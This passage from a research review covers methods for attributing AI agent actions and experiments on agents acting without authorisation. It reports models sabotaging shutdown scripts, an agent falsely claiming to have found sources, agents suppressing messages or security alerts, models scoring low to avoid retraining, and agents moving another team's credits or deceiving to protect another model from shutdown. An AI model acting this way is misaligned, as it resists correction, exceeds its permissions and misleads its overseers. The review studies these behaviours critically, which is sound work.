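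In another run, the agent fails to find a report online, claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes a training manual anyway. According to the scores, the manual came mainly from details in the user's request, which is good evidence that the claim was false. This finding would be useful to an investigator, and it doesn't require looking inside the network.

For a numerical test of the second stage, five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action. Qian and colleagues kept only the sentences that all five had marked. They then checked how often each method ranked at least one of these near the top:

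| Method | In top 1 | In top 3 | In top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 93.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out (remove one sentence at a time) | 81.25% | 93.75% | 100% |
| ContextCite (remove random sets of sentences and fit a linear model) | 81.25% | 93.75% | 93.75% |

These figures are all multiples of 1/16, so Drop plus Hold may lead by only two test items. The test also measures agreement with what people find plausible, and people could be wrong about what influenced the model.

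*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) put the first stage to a harder test. It compared methods on 1,041 questions about the actions of agents running on GPT-4.1. An AI model drafted the reference answers and people checked them. Since GPT-4.1's weights are not public, three small open models stood in for it. Across the three stand-ins, temporal gain ranked the correct source first for 25.9%, 6.5% and 0.1% of questions, while leave-one-out did so for 45.2%, 34.3% and 32.5%.

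This test differs somewhat from how Qian and colleagues used the method, which was with the agent's own model. The method was also at a disadvantage because each question concerned one aspect of an action, and the method cannot take the question into account. But that limitation is a real weakness. Suppose an agent cancels a flight reservation because the airline's policy allows it and the customer has confirmed, but takes the reservation number from the customer's original request. A single ranking of what caused the action mixes the reasons for cancelling with the source of the number.

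### When a fact appears twice

Agents repeat themselves, and tools often return the same information more than once. Suppose a fact appears at step 2 and again at step 5. The agent takes a certain action with probability 0.9 if it has seen either copy or both, and 0.1 if it has seen neither. The full effect of the fact on the log-probability is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Three methods divide it differently:

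| Method | Step 2 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal gain | 2.20 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Removing either copy alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Temporal gain gives all the credit to the copy that came first. The Shapley value averages two orders, and in each the first copy gets 2.20 and the other gets nothing.

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that when two inputs have identical roles and only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives both zero credit, while Shapley values give them equal credit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of agents. If every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out scores collapse because the clone does the missing agent's work.

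The most useful row of the table depends on the purpose. Someone shortening a prompt can rely on the zeros, as long as they delete only one copy. Someone tracing where the agent first got the fact needs step 2. Someone trying to stop the fact from influencing the agent has to remove both copies, and only the Shapley values flag both. Drop plus Hold would do reasonably well if applied to step 5, since both copies score 0 and an irrelevant sentence scores −2.20. But step 5 has no temporal gain, so the first stage would probably never select it.

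Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues give a realistic example from a simulated shop. An agent finds a customer's ZIP code in an old order at step 12, uses it to redirect a parcel at step 17, and then enters it in the customer's account. Their own method, which combines gradients with similarity to the question, attributed the ZIP code to step 17 instead of step 12. In 73.3% of the method's errors on such details, the source it gave was a later mention.

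Similarly, an agent may retrieve a memory that recommends something it has already decided to do. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) classifies such cases by what the agent had written before the memory arrived. If the agent had already made the decision, the memory had no influence. If it had only mentioned the option, we can't tell from the record whether the memory influenced it. In the refund case, we would therefore check whether the agent was already leaning towards a refund before it retrieved the entry about high scores.

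### Shapley values for tools, components and instructions

Shapley values handle repetition well, but they require so much computation that researchers have mostly applied them to agents by scoring a few large parts.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) scores the tools available to an agent. The agent answers the same request with different sets of tools, and the method values each set by how similar in meaning the resulting answer is to the answer with all the tools. With eight tools there are 256 sets, and the method samples about 130. On a request to calculate (5+6)×3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98 in three repetitions. Across requests, removing the top-scoring tool reduced similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This is a weak check because the method also removes tools to calculate the scores. The method covers only single exchanges and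 ignores the order in which the agent calls its tools.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, scores the components that developers add to a language model to turn it into an agent. With five components there are only 32 combinations, so Liu could run them all and compute exact values. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems:

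| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection on its own work | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Working memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The units are benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Planning" means an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, and on average it made the agent worse. On HotpotQA, an agent with tools alone scored 32% higher than one with all five components. These values are specific to the combination of model and task. For example, adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's HotpotQA score but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's score.

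Developers also give agents "skills", written instructions for a type of task. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the steps of three skills by running an agent with every possible subset of steps, between 512 and 2,048 versions per skill. Leave-one-out produced many ties, while Shapley values separated the steps more clearly. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values also reduced success fastest. A step that told a scheduling agent when to consider a different machine scored 0.116, while one that only explained why a problem occurs in Word documents scored −0.019. If the steps depend closely on one another, however, removing any of them may break the whole procedure, and a high score is then a poor measure of how useful that step's advice is.

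In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) score individual rules that an agent retrieves from memory. They run the model on the same problem with different subsets of the rules and check whether each answer is correct. The agent is then more likely to retrieve rules with better scores for later problems.

AgentSHAP explains the content of one answer, but the other three studies explain performance. A planning score of −0.029 doesn't mean that planning caused any particular wrong answer, and planning may have helped with some questions. Similarly, if the company measured performance by customer ratings, the memory of highly rated refunds might get a high Shapley value because customers like refunds, but that value wouldn't show whether the memory caused this refund.

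### Explaining the thought behind the action

In one of Qian and colleagues' runs, the agent is a fitness coach whose instructions favour heavy lifting. The user reports a knee injury from squats, and the agent replies with a gentler plan. Later the user wants to train legs again, and the agent recommends low-impact exercises. The highest-scoring component is the agent's own earlier reply, not the user's report of the injury. This may well be correct, since the reply contained the gentler plan, but it explains the agent's caution by its earlier caution, which also needs explaining.

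We can repeat the attribution, explaining the reply by scoring the history before it, and continue backwards until we reach text that the agent did not write. The benchmark in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reflects this idea. It labels one primary cause in each of more than 1,300 runs and, for some unsafe actions, an ordered chain of other contributing components.

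*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) automates the backward search. It scores all earlier turns of a conversation for their influence on a statement and keeps up to three. If the agent wrote one of these turns, the method repeats the process there. If a turn is a tool result, the method goes to the call that produced it and looks for the source of that call's inputs. It stops at messages from the user or the system.

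In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. Repeating the attribution identifies the turn where the agent decided that the customer was eligible, and then the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a much earlier tool result.

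On a set of airline and retail conversations, repetition raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average, using two scoring methods based on attention (the internal weights a language model uses to draw on earlier text). The links between turns were less reliable, with the best version reaching an F1 score of 62.8 out of 100. AI models produced the reference answers, and people checked only a sample and the hardest disagreements. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure agreement with these answers, not with what happened inside the model.

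The number of attribution rounds depends on how many turns the search follows at each stage, k, and how far back it goes, d. The worst case is about kᵈ rounds, which is 6,561 for their settings of 3 and 8. Their method doesn't trace the same turn twice, so a conversation of 27 turns can't need more than 27 rounds. With attention, each round takes one pass through the model. Leave-one-out needs a pass for every component in every round, and exact Shapley values would need far more.

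Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, give a formula for passing credit all the way back at once:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

A is a table of direct influence. Each row divides the credit for one piece of generated text among the pieces before it. I is the identity matrix, and Y is the total influence. A² covers influence that passes through one intermediate piece, A³ through two, and so on. Suppose 0.8 of the credit for the refund goes to the agent's thought and 0.2 to the customer's question, while 0.9 of the credit for the thought goes to the memory and 0.1 to the question. The memory then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the credit for the refund, and the question gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

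To make this work, Walker and Ewetz set negative influences to zero, so a company policy that made the refund less likely would not appear in the explanation. They present the formula as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

Multiplying shares can also credit the wrong source. If the memory supplied most of the thought's wording but the decision to refund came from the customer's angry tone, the memory would still get 0.72. Tang and colleagues' search can have the same problem, because after the first round it explains each whole turn, not just the part that influenced the next one.

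Resampling avoids this. We could delete the memory entry and let the agent write new thoughts and choose new actions from that point on. The change in how often it issues a refund is the entry's full effect, including its effect through the agent's thoughts. Deleting the entry also removes any copies the agent would later have made of it, but not copies from an independent source.

Even then, we would know that the entry caused the refund but not why this agent gave it so much weight. The agent might tend to repeat whatever it did before, or it might be trying to get high scores. The entry mentions both a refund and a high score, so deleting it can't show which explanation is right. We would have to change the entry and see what the agent does. For example, we could change it to a refund that received a low score or a replacement parcel that received a high one.

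## Shutdown resistance and other unsanctioned acts: changing the agent's situation

Changing the refund agent's memory entry from a high score to a low one would test the effect of the entry's meaning, not just its presence. Researchers have run many similar experiments on agents that do things nobody authorised. They vary a situational factor, such as whether the agent faces replacement or whether a person will check its work, run the agent many times under each version, and compare how often it misbehaves. These experiments still explain behaviour by input factors, but a person would recognise each factor as a possible reason, and the experiments explain a rate across many runs instead of a single action.

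### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known of these experiments come from Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. An agent works through a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, it receives a notice that the next request will shut down its machine. The agent can find and edit the script that performs the shutdown.

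In Palisade's first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged this script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with an explicit one, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's later tests, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to interfere.

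The rate of resistance varied with the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. The models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers usually put their most authoritative instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the user's messages. A small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs with OpenAI's o4-mini when the system prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

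These rates don't show why an agent disables the script. It might be trying to survive or to finish the maths, or it might take the notice to be part of a puzzle.

### Changing the instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and examined what the model wrote immediately after the shutdown notice. In one version, the prompt warned the model about the notice and told it to comply. Whenever the model did not comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task, or at least to avoid losing its progress. The user had asked it both to finish the task and to comply with the shutdown, and the shutdown made it impossible to do both.

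A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acted, but this explanation made a prediction that the team could test: clearer priorities should remove the behaviour. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to tell whether a bad act reflects bad intent, also begins by generating hypotheses about the cause, because an act that looks malicious may come from confusion. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times:

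| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original, with no advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over all else | 100% |
| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

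In 500 runs of each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid the shutdown either.

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but it did not necessarily sabotage the script in the other 93%. The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to save results or submit early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

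The last row is the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist shutdown after the maths as before it, but none of the three models resisted afterwards.

The row about wiping and replacement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers added this threat only to a version in which the model already complied every time, so they tested whether the threat could overcome a very clear instruction. A small effect would have been easier to detect in the 84% version, where compliance could rise or fall. The precedence instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems, in addition to setting the priority. The researchers added the second part because the model had sometimes mistakenly stopped acting altogether as a way to accept a shutdown. Correcting that mistake may account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

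The puzzle explanation also had some support. In 33% of the non-compliant runs of the original version, Gemini generated text questioning whether the notice was part of the real challenge. With the advance warning, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of them included such text.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and also found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording. DeepMind concluded that models might still have a mild preference for survival, but that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to measure it.

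### What the two sides dispute

Many people worry about shutdown resistance because of an argument called instrumental convergence. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, so it usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. An agent that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths fits this argument exactly.

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's post, one critic objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. On this account, the model's reasoning still favours avoiding shutdown, but an explicit instruction outweighs it. Developers can't write an instruction in advance against every harmful act that might be useful to an agent. Another critic doubted that the advance warning was ambiguous, arguing that if someone told you to let them take your pen during a maths quiz, you wouldn't hide it.

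One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. An agent may avoid shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just received, or because training has made it preserve itself whatever the task. The first kind, combined with ordinary instruction following, is enough to explain all the results, so the experiment provides no further evidence for the second. The distinction matters because, if an agent's goal comes from its prompt, a developer can also use the prompt to limit how the agent pursues it. The first critic was still concerned, because an agent that works out anew in every task that shutdown would get in the way could be about as dangerous as one with a permanent desire to survive.

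Palisade later said that the two groups agree on the main point, that the resistance comes substantially from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general motive to survive. Palisade said it had never claimed such a survival motive. It added that the precedence instruction had not eliminated resistance in every model it tested.

The two explanations are compatible. The unclear instruction is an input factor, and the inference that a shutdown would prevent the agent from finishing is a mediator, like the written plan that led to a payment in the earlier example. Clarifying the instruction can stop the behaviour while leaving the agent just as able to make the inference. So the experiment identifies a factor developers can change, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave in situations the instruction doesn't cover.

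*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A model about to take an arithmetic test reads that if it scores above 50%, its developers won't deploy it and will train it to lose some of its knowledge. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, which looks like self-preservation. But in its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score. After the researchers deleted the sentence and rewrote the documentation, the rate fell to 4.2%. Similar changes lowered o3's rate from 31.6% to 0%.

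They concluded that confusion about the user's wishes fully explained the low scores. But they had also lengthened the file and moved the consequences of a high score to a changelog at the bottom, which probably made the threat less noticeable. It is hard to change only one thing when editing by hand.

### Twelve factors at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), addresses this problem by varying many factors independently across 11 simulated settings. Each setting gives an agent an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting on its own in a way that violates norms or human intentions. In one, the agent selects messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the agent. In another, it filters email and can mark a security alert about an AI as spam. The researchers adapted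 three settings from a study in which agents blackmailed an executive, but most of the acts they measured are much milder than blackmail.

They chose 12 situational factors. Six are "strategic", because they affect what an agent pursuing a goal would gain or risk by misbehaving:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
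| Whether the agent's goal conflicts with the humans' | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Threat of replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would achieve anything | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

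The researchers describe this division as a judgement call. For each run they drew a value for every factor at random, independently of the others, with a few exceptions where a factor didn't fit a setting. An AI judge then checked the run against a description of the specific act. They collected 628,653 runs across 23 models, and the judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of the runs. The rate ranged from zero for many combinations of model and setting to nearly 100% for a few.

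They summarised the data with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned act})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-b-c_1(F_1)-\dots-c_{12}(F_{12})\bigr)}$$

F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the 12 factors, b sets the starting rate for a particular model and setting, and c_i(F_i) is the amount factor i's value adds or subtracts.

The effects are easiest to read as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In this formula, changing a factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. For example, doubling the odds raises a probability of 33% (odds of 1 to 2) to 50% (odds of 1 to 1), but it raises 1% only to about 2%, and 96% to about 98%. Järviniemi and colleagues preferred this scale because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

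Suppose an agent suppresses a message in 10% of runs, or odds of 1 to 9. If a stated goal multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a goal conflict does the same, the odds with both are 2.25 to 9, a rate of 20%. If an instruction against misaligned behaviour then halves the odds, the rate falls to about 11%.

The formula assumes that each factor has the same odds ratio whatever the other factors are, so it can't represent a threat that matters only when the instructions are unclear. The shutdown experiments left that possibility open. For a few combinations of model and setting, the researchers also estimated how much of the behaviour any function of the situation could predict. A fuller regression, which included details specific to each setting, captured about half of this on average. In many cases the 12 factors alone captured much less.

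### What mattered

The factors with the largest effects were stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. AISI's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, gives an odds ratio of roughly 1.5 for the effect of a stated goal or a goal conflict. When either factor had a clear effect in a particular model and setting, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of cases. Threats to the agent had less consistent effects.

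To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each group improved the regression's fit to the data:

$$\text{strategic share}=\frac{A'-B'+C'}{2C'}$$

A′ is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B′ from the non-strategic factors alone, and C′ from all 12 together. If these are 50, 40 and 80, the strategic share is 90/160, or about 56%. This share is a two-player Shapley value divided by the total improvement. The Shapley value is the average of what the strategic factors add when they come first (50) and when they come second (80 − 40 = 40). We used the same calculation to divide credit between income and debt for a loan decision, but here it divides credit for a pattern across thousands of runs.

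The strategic share was slightly over half, and for most of the 17 models with enough data it was between 30% and 70%. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI points out that a different choice of factors might have changed the split. The share is evidence that both kinds of factor matter, but it doesn't measure how much a model schemes.

More capable models tended to respond more strongly to goal conflicts, though models varied a lot. The largest effects have a more innocent explanation than agents pursuing their own goals against people, though the overall trend could be an early sign of that. In one setting, a user asks the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often asked the user for clarification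 first when there was one. Järviniemi and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found nothing obviously misaligned, since a serious disagreement may be a good reason to check. These models also often wrote that they might be in a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Finding rare behaviour without biasing the result

In the first versions of AISI's settings, the agents usually didn't misbehave, so the researchers had to revise the settings until the agents did. This creates a risk of circular analysis, which means using the same search both to find an effect and to explain it.

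Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs, whether or not it faces a threat. Researchers write 20 versions of a scenario with a threat and run each 100 times. The version with the most misbehavior will typically show about five cases by chance. If they then remove the threat from that version and see two cases, the count has fallen because they selected an unusually high result, but they may conclude that the threat more than doubled the rate.

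To limit bias, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision on random combinations of factors, not only on the combination they expected to produce the most misbehaviour, and chose the models for these tests at random. They also registered their main questions and methods before running the study. Some bias may remain, because they drew certain values more often, such as goal conflict in 75% of runs, and so received more feedback on how well their revisions worked under those values. The settings also aren't typical of ordinary use, because the researchers designed them to produce misbehaviour.

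The same concern applies to the shutdown experiments, where readers can't tell from the published rates how many prompts the researchers tried first. Palisade has acknowledged that this matters and said it found the behaviour on about its second attempt.

### What a goal adds to a list of factors

AISI's regression can predict what happens if you add a goal conflict to one of its 11 settings. It is much less useful for an untested setting, where different factors may matter. Explaining an agent's behavior by a goal or a disposition is meant to help with such settings. A disposition is a lasting tendency, such as a reluctance to tamper with procedures people have set up. A goal is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about by whatever means are available.

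Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a new model that rarely interferes with shutdown procedures. It may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or it may have become less willing to interfere with any established process. We can't tell which from how often it interferes, but the difference would matter if the threat took another form, such as an email recommending the model's replacement. They suggest comparing how often a model interferes when interfering can change the outcome and when it can't. If it acts to preserve itself, it should interfere less when interfering is useless.

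AISI's study included a factor of this kind, whether the act would achieve anything, and found that it had only a small effect. This is some evidence against the view that these agents misbehave mainly for the sake of the consequences. However, the agents may not have noticed the clues about whether an act would work, because these were often subtle, while goal conflicts and threats could take up several paragraphs.

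Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, found a larger effect of usefulness. They gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited. Across 1,680 runs, the models took the shortcut 5.1% of the time, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. These were the effects of changing one thing at a time:

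| Change | Effect on the shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the policy vague | +4.8 |
| Making success critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential framing to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, an odds ratio of about 11. In one of these tasks, a computing budget was 500 credits short and the official remedies weren't enough. GLM-5.1 moved the credits from another team's account, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. So at least some agents take shortcuts because doing so helps with the task, and dramatic language about the stakes seems to matter much less. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their results don't reveal the models'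 underlying goals, and they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

Some experiments can't distinguish between goals even when the effects are consistent. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested prompts that stressed the importance of the task, the model's own value, or long-term interests. All three increased risky choices in every model, which the paper attributes to a stronger tendency towards self-preservation. But one prompt told the model that fulfilling its mission mattered most, which should also increase risky choices in an agent that cares only about its task.

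Better evidence would come from situations in which the candidate goals predict different behaviour:

| Situation | If the agent is trying to finish its task | If the agent is trying to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Complies | Resists |
| Another machine can finish the task after shutdown | Complies | Resists |
| A rule blocks the task but doesn't threaten the agent | Looks for a way round it | Has no special reason to break it |

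The results so far favour the first explanation. Google DeepMind ran a version of the first test, and all three models complied. The budget shortfall resembles the third test, and GLM-5.1 found a way round the rule. The evidence would be stronger if the same agent behaved as predicted in all three situations, switched methods when researchers blocked its first one, and stopped when the act no longer helped. Researchers should also make their predictions before the experiment, because it is easy to think of a goal that fits known results.

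Even then, we might not find a unique answer, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about (*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, 2025). With animals, we can start from familiar drives such as feeding and fleeing, but we have no such list for language models. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy, such as that the agent always acts optimally.

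The evidence for self-preservation in particular is limited. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous capabilities and tendencies and rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence for it has significant weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. They covered systems available up to mid-2025, and none of the studies provided strong evidence about behaviour in real use.

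A newer result doesn't fit either column of the table. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a simple task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven acted to protect the other model, including by deception and by disabling the shutdown. An agent that cared only about its task would have completed it, and one that cared only about its own survival would have had no obvious reason to help. The models may have a broader aversion to shutting down AI systems, or they may have been acting out a familiar story about AI. Researchers could begin to separate these possibilities by replacing the other model with an ordinary program that the task would also shut down.

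## Airline-booking agents: finding failures in transcripts

Most agent failures are more ordinary than sabotaging a shutdown script. For example, an airline's agent might move a customer to the wrong flight, or give up halfway and transfer the customer to a human. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that developers can't find where such a run went wrong from attribution scores for single outputs, and that an explanation has to cover the whole trajectory. To support this, they compared a text classifier with agents that serve airline customers and search the web.

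### Job adverts and airline customers

The classifier sorts online job adverts into IT jobs and everything else. Chaduvula and colleagues built one version from weighted word counts and another from a small neural network. They then altered the adverts and measured how closely the new ranking of influential words matched the original. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for the word-count version and 0.61 for the neural network, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

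A stable ranking may still be unfaithful, since a method that returned the same words for every advert would score a perfect 1. The study also has no comparable figure for agents, so we can't conclude from these numbers that attribution works better for classifiers.

The airline tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses a fixed set of tools to search for, rebook and cancel flights for a simulated customer. Success depends on the final state of the airline's database, so a run can end politely and still be a failure. An agent running on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 tasks. GPT-5 then acted as a judge. It went through the record of each run, without access to the outcome, and flagged any of six rules that the agent had broken. Chaduvula and colleagues print the results as proportions, which correspond to these counts:

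| Rule | Flagged in failed runs (of 19) | Flagged in successful runs (of 31) | Success rate with flag | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a consistent picture of the situation (state tracking) | 10 | 6 | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Act in line with the customer's goal | 12 | 13 | 52% | 72% |
| Stick to a coherent plan | 4 | 4 | 50% | 64% |
| Notice errors and recover | 13 | 21 | 62% | 62.5% |
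| Choose the right tool | 5 | 9 | 64% | 61% |
| Use tools correctly | 6 | 14 | 70% | 57% |

An agent breaks the state-tracking rule if, for example, it keeps using a travel date that the customer has since changed. The flag for breaking this rule had the strongest link to failure. Chaduvula and colleagues describe a gradual failure in which each step looks reasonable, but the agent's understanding of the situation becomes less accurate until a final tool call does damage that the agent can't undo.

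### A comparison with 16 runs on one side

The judge flagged inconsistent state tracking in 16 runs, six of which succeeded (37.5%). Of the other 34 runs, 25 succeeded (73.5%). The 49% reduction in the probability of success given in the paper's abstract is relative, and corresponds to a drop of 36 percentage points.

The totals are uncertain. All six rows of the table fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 28 successes and 22 failures. If three of the 31 successes were failures, the direction of the result would stay the same, but the gap could be anywhere from 27 to 55 points, depending on how many of the three had a flag. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is weak evidence because the flag is the strongest of six, and a standard correction for six comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.16.

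Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that poor state tracking made the runs fail. Long or complicated requests could cause both. The judge may also be quicker to flag inconsistencies in a conversation that is visibly going badly, even if it doesn't know the outcome. In the last row of the table, runs with faulty tool use succeeded more often than runs without it, but this doesn't show that misusing tools helps. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that those agents were attempting more complex operations, and they acknowledge that their flags support mainly correlational conclusions. A causal test would correct the agent's mistakes about the state partway through a run and measure whether it then succeeds more often.

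The second benchmark, AssistantBench, adds very little. Its tasks require finding information on the web, and the agent, this time running on GPT-4.1, succeeded at two of 33. The judge flagged poor tool choice in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call such errors "hard blockers", but even if the flag were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither success was flagged.

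### SHAP on a model of the flags

Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to its six flags, trained a logistic regression to predict success from the flags, and applied SHAP to that regression. The most influential flags were those for the rules about the customer's goal, state tracking and correct tool use. This list summarises all 50 runs and can't show where any one of them went wrong. From this contrast, they conclude that attribution methods are unreliable for diagnosing failures in trajectories. On the project's web page, they make the stronger claim that such methods "fail to diagnose" these failures.

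The experiment doesn't support this conclusion. SHAP explained the regression's predictions, not the agent's choices. The comparison was also unfair, because the judge had the full record of each run while SHAP had only six yes-or-no answers, from which no method could identify a faulty step. A fair test would take the step at which an agent cancels the wrong reservation, score how much the customer's messages and the tool results influenced that action, and compare the scores with the judge's account. The methods that traced a refund to a memory entry work roughly this way.

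Chaduvula and colleagues also don't test whether the judge can point to the step where a breakdown happened. They say that their approach localises breakdowns, but their results are counts of broken rules per run.

Their argument for explaining whole trajectories doesn't depend on this experiment, though. Explaining the last action doesn't show which earlier correction would have prevented the failure, as with the agent that opened the wrong folder long before it deleted a file.

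### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned that question into a definition. The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have let the run succeed:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\,\}$$

Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. τ is the actual run, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run as it would have gone if the agent had corrected its mistake at step t and the later steps had adapted.

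Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, prefer the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable:

$$t^*=\min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation after step } t \text{ fails}\,\}$$

These can identify different steps. For example, in an invented run adapted from Chen and colleagues, a customer asks to move a flight to 14 May.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting it save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
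|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the booking | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | The agent notes the new date as 15 May | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | The agent selects a flight on 15 May | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A checking component approves the flight, and the system at once issues a ticket that nobody can change | Yes | No |
| 5 | The agent tells the customer that everything is arranged | No | No |

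Step 2, where the wrong date first appears, is the decisive step under the counterfactual definition. Under the other definition it is step 4, because the checker could still have caught the mistake. Chen and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that catching such mistakes was the checker's job. Neither answer is simply wrong, since a developer who wants fewer wrong notes would work on step 2, while one who wants a better safeguard would work on step 4.

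Both definitions also have cases they can't handle. If the agent makes two independent mistakes, getting the date and the passenger's name wrong, correcting either one alone still leaves the run a failure, so no single step is decisive in the counterfactual sense. For the same reason, both copies of a repeated fact scored zero when researchers removed one at a time. The inevitability definition fails when the agent stops without booking anything, because no step made success impossible and the agent could have carried on at any point.

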